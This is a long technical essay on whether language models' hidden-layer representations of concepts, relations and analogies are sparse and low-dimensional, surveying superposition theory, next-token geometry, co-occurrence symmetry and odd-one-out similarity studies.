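# Concepts, Relations and Analogies in the Hidden Layers of Language Models: Is Their Geometry Sparse and Low-Dimensional?

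## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, and to make each prediction it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers who study the internals of these models treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask how the points are arranged. For example, they ask whether words for animals sit near one another, whether the step from a country to its capital is the same for every country, and whether a handful of coordinates could replace the thousands.

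Some researchers think language models arrange concepts in a compact and orderly way. The most ambitious version of this claim is that a model places object concepts, the relations between them and analogies in one geometric scheme that is low-dimensional, sparse, stable and readable by people. The idea grew out of work on word vectors in 2013, and researchers still pursue it. For example, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports that language models arrange their representations to encode relational patterns even across distant domains, such as words for the state of water and words for temperature. But Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that there is no accepted theory of how these models organise meaning. The ambitious claim also combines several statements that could be true or false separately.

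### From text to activations

A model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a fixed table. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own.

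Each of the two parts computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

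A hidden layer is any stage between the input text and the predicted token, and an activation is the vector a layer produces for one token in a particular text. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. A few layers later, the two activations differ because attention has added information from different surrounding words.

The vectors are long. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. For a current example, the architecture overview *DeepSeek V4* lists 61 layers and a vector length of 7,168 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026. (That model also departs from the simple picture of one running vector. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes connections that widen the residual stream, by a factor of 4 according to the configuration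 file that SemiAnalysis cites.)

The individual numbers in the list have no special standing. One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. If the third number was large for animals before the rotation, it might not be afterwards. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) starts from the observation that two separately trained networks can also hold the same structure in different numbers, and even in lists of different lengths. So a claim about geometry has to be about properties that rotation doesn't change, such as distances, angles and the number of dimensions a cloud of points occupies.

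### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A direction is a line through activation space. The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$ of length one. It is computed by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If the dot product is high for texts about mountains and low for other texts, the direction may measure a concept. One activation lies some way along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation has sizeable dot products with the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

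A few directions together span a subspace, a flat region like a sheet of paper in a room. Researchers usually find one with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. If three of these directions account for nearly all the variation, the points lie close to a three-dimensional flat region, however many numbers each vector has.

A manifold may also curve. The manifold hypothesis, the starting point of *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), is that high-dimensional real-world data often lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which can be smaller than the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it.

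The days of the week make the difference concrete. Put them at equal steps around a circle, with day number $k$ (counting from 0) at

$$(\cos(360^\circ k/7),\ \sin(360^\circ k/7)).$$

Monday is at (1, 0) on the unit circle, Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). No straight line passes through the points for all seven days, so the circle needs two linear dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on it.

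In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days and months in calendar order. To test whether a circle should count as one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, as different breeds of dog might be. A circle can't be split in either way, since the horizontal coordinate of a point on it limits the vertical one to at most two values.

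Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve with more bends when they studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text to predict the line break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one, inside a subspace where six dimensions capture 95% of the variance. A straight-line regression still predicts the count from the activations very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a good linear fit does not show that the count lies along a single line.

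The weekday circle can also mislead, because researchers draw it through only seven average points, one for each day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model represents anything between those points. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts the representation slightly towards the neighbouring day, which suggested that the circle might be a continuous clock. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" do, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Activations from ordinary web text clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty. I think the seven states really are arranged in a circle, but the data so far do not support a continuous ring.

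### Low-dimensional, sparse and compressed

These three words mean different things, but people often use them interchangeably and so treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

If a cloud of points in a 100-dimensional space lies on one three-dimensional plane, three coordinates are enough to locate any point, so the cloud is low-dimensional. But a typical point has non-zero values in all 100 of the original coordinates, so it is not sparse in them.

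Now take a dictionary of 1,000 directions in the same space, and build each point from just three of them:

$$x = a_i d_i + a_j d_j + a_k d_k.$$

Each point is sparse because it uses only three of the 1,000 dictionary items. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three items, and each choice gives its own three-dimensional subspace, oriented differently from the others. Together, the points fill all 100 dimensions unless the dictionary itself lies in a lower-dimensional subspace. PCA, which measures the whole cloud, would correctly find no low-dimensional structure. A method that compares each point only with its closest neighbours could also correctly give an answer of three, if enough points lay in the same subspace.

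(A dictionary with more items than the space has dimensions forces some of the directions to overlap. Researchers call this superposition when a model stores its concepts that way.)

Sparsity is always relative to a dictionary. If the dictionary had a separate entry for every point, any set of points would be perfectly sparse, with one entry per point. So the claim that a code is sparse is only interesting if the dictionary is much smaller than the set of points it describes, and if it also works on points that weren't used to build it.

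Compression means keeping less information about individual items while preserving what matters for some purpose, so the term is meaningless unless the purpose is specified. A model that only has to predict whether a bank is open can merge the five weekdays into one state without losing anything it needs, but that state can't be used to answer "What day comes after Tuesday?" Compression also need not lower the dimension. Rounding each of 100 coordinates to plus or minus one removes most of the detail about each point, but the cloud of points still occupies 100 dimensions. Conversely, a shorter description need not discard anything, since three coordinates exactly specify a point on the plane above.

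An object can be both low-dimensional and sparse, as the character count is. Besides the curve, Gurnee and colleagues found ten items in a learned dictionary of 10 million that respond to different ranges of the count. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together are enough to rebuild the 150 average points quite closely. The researchers treat the curve and the ten items as two descriptions of the same thing, useful for different purposes.

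### How relations became offsets

The claim about relations has its origin in word vectors, an older technology that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the vectors that a neural language model had learned in its input layer. They found that each relation seemed to have its own characteristic offset. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is very close to "queen":

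$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}.$$

The step from man to king is nearly the same as the step from woman to queen, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Nobody had trained the model to do this. The method answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions correctly. It failed on most of them, but guessing from the whole vocabulary would score close to zero. It also beat the best earlier systems on a standard test of semantic relations. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) then introduced new architectures designed to maximise the accuracy of this arithmetic, and a larger test set to measure it.

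Later work cast doubt on the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a broader benchmark. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found a flaw in the standard test. Offsets from countries to cities may point in a similar direction even when the pairs are wrong, as with France to London and China to Ottawa, because countries occupy one region and cities another. To show a real relation, the offsets of the correct pairs, France to Paris and China to Beijing, must agree better than those of mismatched pairs. Using measures that separate the two effects, they concluded that several popular word embeddings do encode regularities. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin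 separating hyperplanes* (2020) assumes only that a flat boundary can separate the source words of a relation from its target words, and does not require parallel offsets.

All of this concerns one vector per word. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the arithmetic works on the context-dependent activations of a modern model.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If the step from male to female is the same everywhere, then gender is a direction, and it is tempting to suppose that everything else is too. That is the linear representation hypothesis: a model encodes concepts as directions that add together. In symbols, an activation is

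$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an even barer version, a plain sum of one vector per concept. Notice that nothing in the formula makes $h$ sparse or low-dimensional. It is sparse only if most of the $a_i$ are zero, and a collection of activations is low-dimensional only if the directions in use span few dimensions.

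Researchers have meant different things by the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues say it has historically had two parts, that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that the model's state is a sparse sum of them. They dispute the first part. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an influential earlier definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity, which Olah considers the deeper claim, means that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a stronger presence of a concept gives a longer vector. A circular representation of the weekdays is compatible with mathematical linearity but not with the claim that every concept is a line, so Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the "strong" hypothesis that all features are linear directions.

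The "weak" hypothesis, that some features are linear directions, has the opposite problem. No counterexample can refute it, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which features are linear. To make claims testable, Lee and colleagues propose that each one name a model, a layer, a feature and a set of texts. The claim is true if there is a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that $Wh + b$ predicts the feature on those texts with an average error below a stated tolerance.

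Whether a linear readout succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used the readouts to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Even a perfect readout shows only that the information is present in the activation. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which we change the activation and check whether the output changes to match.

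### Six claims in one

With these terms the ambitious claim comes apart into six.

1. Concepts lie on low-dimensional shapes. This is false if the activations for, say, kitchen objects need about as many coordinates as the activations for an arbitrary mix of words.
2. The code is sparse, meaning that a few items from a large dictionary rebuild an activation well. A low dimension count does not establish this, as the plane in 100 dimensions shows.
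3. Relations and analogies follow the same order as the objects. A model could place animals very neatly and still have no common step from an animal to its young.
4. Training causes the structure. If an untrained network with random weights shows the same pattern, or if the measurement produces it from anything, training gets no credit.
5. The structure is stable across training runs, contexts and models. Because coordinates are arbitrary, stability here can only mean that the shape recurs after a suitable rotation or other stated transformation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the linear hypothesis itself, calling it a family whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.
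6. The parts are interpretable, so that people can say what each one stands for and check that they are right.

Evidence for one of these claims supports the others less than one might hope. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish the form of a representation from its universality across models and its accessibility to human concepts. They note that two models could converge on the same internal distinction even if people have no adequate concept for it. Such a case would satisfy the claim about stability but not the one about interpretability.

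### Where sparsity can come from

A reported sparse code could have come from any of three sources, and these have very different implications for what the model is like.

Sparsity could come from the data. Most sentences are about very few of the possible topics, and hardly any mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Any accurate record of which topics a text contains will therefore be mostly zeros, whether or not a language model produces it. Shapes can also come from the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) recovers a circle of months from statistics on which words occur together.

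It could come from the trained model, if training has given separate concepts their own nearly independent directions, so that each activation really is a sum of a few of those directions. The ambitious claim is true only if this is the case.

Or it could come from the analyst's method. The standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a dictionary, and the quantity it minimises has the form

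$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \times \text{number of active items}.$$

The second term penalizes every item in use, so raising $\lambda$ makes the code sparser whatever the activations look like. Sparse output is therefore not a finding about the activations. The informative measure is the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, compared with the error on activations from an untrained network or on random data with similar statistics.

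Low dimension can also be an artefact. Any seven points fit in a flat region of six dimensions, so the averages for the seven weekdays will do so in any model, trained or not. Averaging also removes whatever else varies between texts. The 95% figure for the character count therefore applies to 150 averages, and doesn't show how much of a single activation those six dimensions explain. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives independent support for the character-count result. When they replaced only the part of the activation inside the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's line-breaking changed accordingly.

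## Why training on text could produce such a geometry

To train a language model, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, over a very large amount of text. This objective has no term for concepts, circles or flat planes, so if a compact geometry appears anyway, there ought to be a reason.

Theorists have tried to explain this geometry through four factors: the limit on how many concepts fit into a vector, the next-token objective, the statistics of text, and the design of the network. The assumptions behind each derivation matter, because proving that a sparse code could be read out of an activation does not prove that ordinary training puts one there.

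### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A model that needs more concepts than it has dimensions must either drop some of them or resort to superposition.

Overlap makes activations ambiguous. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours in a plane, where red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. If each colour may use at most two of the three directions, each point stands for only one colour, but white, which needs all three, can't be represented.

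So sparsity makes overlap affordable, and compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, tells us how much sparsity is enough. Take a dictionary of $n$ directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each of length one. Its coherence is the largest overlap between any two of them:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j|.$$

An activation that combines $k$ of these directions has no other description that is equally sparse if

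$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

To prove this, suppose two different combinations of $k$ directions gave the same activation. Their difference is a combination of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Let $c$ be its largest coefficient in absolute value. The other directions, at most $2k - 1$ of them, have to cancel that term, and each can contribute at most $\mu |c|$. They can only cancel it if $(2k-1)\mu$ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

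A realistic example is 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, but the largest overlap among all five billion pairs is about 0.11, by the standard estimate $\sqrt{4 \ln n / d}$. With an overlap that large, the condition guarantees recovery only when $k$, the number of active concepts, is at most five.

Choosing the directions more carefully helps, up to a point. No arrangement can have a coherence below the Welch bound,

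$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.0153 here. If 100,000 directions could be spread that perfectly, the guarantee would rise to 33 active concepts.

These figures are far too pessimistic for most purposes, because the guarantee covers the worst possible set of concepts, in which every overlap is as large as the largest of the five billion and all have the same sign. In a typical set, the overlaps are much smaller and have mixed signs, so they mostly cancel. If 30 random concepts are active with strength 1, their combined interference on an absent concept is around $\sqrt{30/4096}$, or 0.086, while a concept that is present reads about 1. A decoder that counts everything above 0.5 as present would misclassify at least one of the 100,000 concepts in fewer than one in a thousand tries.

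Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. For well-spread directions, a simple threshold decoder can handle every set of active concepts up to a size that grows like $\sqrt{d}$, and nearly all sets up to a size that grows like $d / \log n$. (Only the growth rates are useful here. The constants in their typical-case theorem are so cautious that it guarantees nothing for the random directions above.)

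All of this assumes that the dictionary and the sparse set of active concepts already exist. It shows that a model could use superposition and still recover which concepts are active. Finding out whether training produces superposition requires training a model.

The usual test case is a toy network that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its input is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zeros. The network squeezes the list into a short vector and has to rebuild it on the other side. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained such networks on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of normal length and let the others shrink almost to nothing, although no feature was more useful than any other. Wide networks represented them all. The changeover came at a width proportional to

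$$E \log(n/E),$$

where $E$ is the number of active features and $n$ the total. For these networks the expression comes to about 265 dimensions, times a constant of order one. Compressed sensing gives the same scaling for the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal, so the networks began to drop features at roughly the width where reading them back would become unreliable. When some features were more common than others, the common ones got vectors first.

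Gradient descent, the standard training method, can therefore produce superposition without any term in the loss that rewards it. But the experimenters made the inputs sparse themselves, the task was only to copy the input, and the analysis assumes that features are linear directions.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy network to explain why larger language models make better predictions. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights. With little superposition, how the error fell with the width $m$ depended on how quickly feature frequencies tailed off. With strong superposition, the error was proportional to $1/m$ across a wide range of frequencies, because squared overlaps between well-spread directions average about $1/m$ and are the main source of error.

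They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The squared overlaps between token vectors in the output matrix also fell roughly as $1/m$.

The agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence for sparse concepts in hidden layers. To compare with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured the matrix that turns the last activation into token scores. The vectors for more than fifty thousand tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions. Random vectors would also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so the measured overlaps show that the token vectors are well spread, but not whether an activation halfway through the network is a sum of a few concept directions. The researchers also did not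 study why language models end up in strong superposition, and some evidence from individual neurons suggests that there is less superposition than people had assumed.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that training forces concepts to add up in a network's activations. They assume that hidden variables, such as whether there is an elephant in a picture, generate the data through some function, that these variables could be recovered from the activations, that every variable matters for the network's task, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Under these conditions, identifiability theory implies that the activations are a linear function of the variables. If the variables are also sparse, compressed sensing can recover them. In a vision network, they found that the activation for an elephant plus the activation for a pink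 ball came close to the activation for a picture of both.

Unlike the recovery theorems, the argument concerns trained networks. But it assumes that the world is sparse, and it idealises training by supposing that real models reach the best possible solution. The invertibility assumption is also strong, because a linear map from many variables into fewer dimensions can be invertible only if something, such as sparsity, restricts which combinations of variables occur.

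### What the next-token objective favours

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from the training objective, without building in any concepts. Their derivation begins with a table that has a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise. The table below is a much smaller version of their plants-and-animals example, with contexts of the form "The organism that ... is".

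| | can move | makes food from sunlight | is warm-blooded | lives in water | bears fruit | grows from a bulb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call the table $S$. Subtracting each column's average from that column gives the centred matrix

$$\tilde S = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right) S,$$

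where $V$ is the number of words. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes it as

$$\tilde S = U \Sigma V_c^\top.$$

Each column of $U$ contains a score for every word, and the matching column of $V_c$ contains a score for every context. The singular value $\sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measures how much of the table the $k$-th pair of columns accounts for.

In the example, the strongest axis has a singular value of $\sqrt 3$, about 1.73. It scores dog and trout at +½ and apple and tulip at −½, so it separates animals from plants even though the table has no column for either category. Two other axes have singular values of 1. One separates dog from trout, and the other separates apple from tulip.

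To connect the table to training, let $W$ hold the output vectors for the words and $H$ the model's final activations for the contexts, so that $WH$ contains the scores from which the model computes its predictions. Training lowers the prediction error, and the analysis adds a small penalty on the squared lengths of all these vectors and lets it go to zero, as a stand-in for very long training by gradient descent. The scores then grow without limit, since no finite score gives a word a probability of exactly zero. Their directions do settle, and the limit depends only on which words can follow which contexts. The centred matrix is a good proxy for that limit (exactly so in symmetric cases), which gives, apart from scale and rotation,

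$$W \approx U \Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad H \approx \Sigma^{1/2} V_c^\top.$$

In the example, this puts dog at a distance of 1.41 from trout and 1.65 from apple. A concept axis in this sense is a pattern of which words can follow which contexts.

The theory also predicts the order in which the axes are learned. With squared error in place of the usual loss, the axis with singular value $\sigma_k$ appears rather suddenly, at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, so the animal–plant axis should appear first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw this order in a two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss. It learned the broad classes by the 20th pass through the data and finer ones, such as "lives in water", between the 40th and the 200th.

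Of the four lines of theory, this one is closest to what language models are trained to optimise, but it shows that they optimise for sparsity only in a special sense. A penalty on the squared lengths of two sets of vectors is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours a small number of axes for the whole vocabulary. It does not limit how many of those axes a single word uses, and an SVD of real text will give most words a non-zero score on most axes. The derivation therefore favours low dimension, to the extent that the singular values of the text fall off quickly, but gives no reason to expect a sparse code.

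The analysis also leaves out most of the transformer. It lets each context's final activation vary freely, as if the layers below could produce any vector. It requires a width at least as large as the vocabulary, whereas real vocabularies are many times larger than the width. Its conclusions apply only to the last layer.

The axes are often hard to interpret, too. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the matrix for 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from simple children's stories, and another from Wikipedia text. Individual axes mostly had no clear meaning, but sorting words by their pattern of plus and minus signs on the top five to seven axes revealed readable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names. The small table shows one way an axis can end up without a clear meaning. Two of its axes have equal singular values, so any rotation of the pair fits equally well, and an SVD program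 may mix "dog against trout" with "apple against tulip" instead of giving each its own axis.

The researchers found similar groups in GPT-2's output vectors. They decomposed these vectors directly because the full table would have taken too much computation, so they didn't test whether the table predicts the groups.

### Structure that is already in the text

If the axes come from a table of the text, it should be possible to predict some of the geometry from the text alone. Word vectors such as word2vec are the easiest case, because they learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The key quantity is the pointwise mutual information,

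$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that word2vec learns the strongest eigenvectors of a matrix that is approximately the PMI matrix. (An eigenvector here is a pattern that gives every word a score.) That is a result about what training does, although for a very shallow network.

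It helps to explain why vector arithmetic solves analogies. *Analogies Explained* (2019) had already proved that vectors built from PMI obey the king–queen equation up to explicit error terms. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, then gave a model of text in which the equation is exact. In their model every word has $d$ attributes, each equal to +1 or −1, and each attribute influences a word's neighbours independently of the others. Independent influences multiply, so their logarithms add. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common,

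$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \gamma_k\, a_k(i)\, a_k(j),$$

where $a_k(i)$ is word $i$'s value on attribute $k$ and $\gamma_k$ is the strength of that attribute. Apart from the constant this is a dot product, so each word can have its attribute values, suitably scaled, as its coordinates. With "royal" and "male" as the two attributes,

$$\underbrace{(1, 1)}_{\text{king}} - \underbrace{(-1, 1)}_{\text{man}} + \underbrace{(-1, -1)}_{\text{woman}} = \underbrace{(1, -1)}_{\text{queen}}.$$

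Twelve attributes allow 4,096 different words, all of which fit into 13 dimensions. Without the logarithm, products of attributes add further eigenvectors, and analogies can fail as the vectors get longer. In the researchers' tests on Wikipedia, vectors from the logarithm also did better than vectors from the raw ratios.

The model also explains the puzzling experimental finding that gender analogies survive even if one deletes every sentence containing a pair such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". With 12 attributes, such pairs occupy only 4,096 of the matrix's 16.8 million entries, so removing them barely changes the main eigenvectors. The other words that appear with "king" and "queen" still provide the information. On Wikipedia data, setting the entries for such pairs to zero also reduced accuracy only slightly.

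Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores some features of language, such as words with several meanings ("bank") and attributes that form hierarchies. The model's code is also dense, meaning that every word has a value of +1 or −1 on every attribute, and this may matter more for the ambitious claim. The model produces low dimension and exact analogies without sparsity, so finding analogies in a language model would not be evidence of a sparse code.

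Circles come from a different regularity. Suppose how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March occur together as often as June and August. Each row of the co-occurrence matrix for the twelve months is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, and using them as coordinates places the months at equal steps around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* proves a general form of this result and finds that real text approximately has the required symmetry. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples, much like the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

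In real text, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. With such a fall-off, the yearly circle can hold at most a little over 60% of the variance among the twelve month vectors. The rest lies in faster waves, which go round twice a year, three times a year and so on, so a concept that needs only one coordinate can spread over many linear dimensions.

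The circle also persisted in word vectors of moderate length when the researchers removed all sentences in which two months occur together. They suggest that the time of year affects many other words as well, so the months can inherit their order from the words that appear near them. The predicted shapes also match activations inside large language models. The theory does not derive this match because its theorems concern word vectors, but other research suggests that language models learn these pairwise statistics early in training and build on them.

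Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, approach curves from the side of the model. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years of a century or the hues of a colour wheel. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. It follows that the representation has the same overall form as the concept: a loop for hues, a curve with two ends for years, and separate points for a concept with separate values. (Separate points are what Gupta and colleagues found for the days of the week.)

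Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between two directions depends only on the squared distance $\delta^2$ between the values. Write it as $g(\delta^2)$, with $g(0) = 1$. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

$$|u - v|^2 = 2 - 2g(\delta^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2.$$

A small step of length $\delta$ in the concept therefore becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,\delta$ in activation space. The length of a path is the sum of its small steps, so every path is scaled by this same factor, and distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends.

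In GPT-2, the order of twentieth-century years along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly (rank correlation above 0.99). The researchers had first isolated the year information with a sparse autoencoder, so this tests the curve's order, not whether the activations are sparse. They also found that the month and weekday loops in Mistral 7B, which look flat in the usual two-dimensional plots, bend through a third dimension.

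Modell and colleagues suggest that a model may bend a line through extra dimensions because this makes more calculations available to the next layer. If a number $z$ is represented on a simple arc, a linear readout can recover $z$ but little else. Their construction uses five dimensions so that a linear readout can recover every polynomial in $z$ up to degree three. This benefit is plausible, but they do not show that training produces the curve for this reason, and the continuous match between values and directions is a hypothesis throughout their paper.

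### Deriving a network from sparse optimisation

One research programme makes sparsity an explicit goal. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, present deep networks as algorithms for compression, in which each layer improves the representation a little. Applied to transformers, the idea leads to an architecture called CRATE, and the objective behind it is sparse rate reduction. In words, the goal is to maximise

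$$\text{bits for all tokens} - \text{bits within subspaces} - \lambda \times \text{number of non-zero coordinates}.$$

"Bits" here means roughly the information needed to record a set of vectors to a fixed precision. Vectors that spread out in many directions need more bits than vectors that bunch together. The first term rewards representations that use the whole space. The second is the total number of bits needed to record the tokens' projections onto several learned subspaces, so subtracting it favours tokens that are compact within each one. The third term penalises activity explicitly, as in a sparse autoencoder.

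An algorithm could improve this objective step by step, and unrolling it means making each step a layer. One step moves the tokens so that they take fewer bits to encode within the subspaces. After some approximations, its formula looks like attention, with tokens influencing one another according to their dot products within each subspace. The next step, which replaces the feed-forward network, compares the result with a dictionary of directions, subtracts a threshold and sets negative values to zero, making the vector sparser. The 2026 edition of the book adds a version for text, in which a token can use information only from earlier tokens.

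This is the only one of the four theories in which the network is designed to perform sparse optimisation. CRATE's attention uses one matrix where an ordinary transformer uses separate matrices for comparing tokens and for moving their content. CRATE's objective also counts non-zero coordinates, so individual coordinates have a special role that they lack in an ordinary residual stream.

Even in CRATE, the objective determines the form of the layers but not their weights. The model learns its subspaces and dictionary by training on an ordinary task loss, so researchers have to measure whether a trained layer improves sparse rate reduction. Buchanan and colleagues write that standard transformers can also be interpreted as compression algorithms of this kind. That interpretation is a conjecture about what the layers have learned, and testing it would require computing the objective at each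 layer of a model that was not designed to optimise it.

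## Object dimensions inferred from a model's similarity judgements

If a language model arranges objects along a few readable dimensions, its judgements about which objects are alike should reflect them. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues tried to recover such dimensions from judgements alone. They described the choices of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 with 66 dimensions each, most of which people could easily name. Both models are now several generations old.

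In every trial, a model received three objects and had to pick the odd one out. The objects came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects, living and non-living. They form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the researchers used a sample of 4.7 million that 12,340 people had already judged online, and put the same triplets to each model. Gemini saw photographs, as the people had. GPT-3.5 can't take images, so it got the name of each object with a short definition from a source such as WordNet or Wikipedia. (Dictionary definitions tend to name a category, so some of the order in GPT-3.5's choices may come from the prompt.)

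### From choices to coordinates

Du and colleagues turned choices into dimensions using Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), a method that *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) developed for human judgements. SPoSE gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers. Each number is meant to measure how much of some property the object has, such as being food or being made of metal.

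At the start the numbers mean nothing. Each of the 1,854 objects gets 100 random values between 0 and 1. For a triplet of objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the method takes the dot product of each of the three pairs as a measure of similarity, and a softmax turns the three dot products into probabilities. The probability that $k$ is the odd one out is the probability that $i$ and $j$ form the most similar pair:

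$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with dog at (2, 0), cat at (1.5, 0) and car at (0, 2). The dot product of dog and cat is 3, and the dot products of the other two pairs are 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, the probability that car is the odd one out is 20.1 / 22.1, or 91%. Dog and cat each have a probability of 4.5%.

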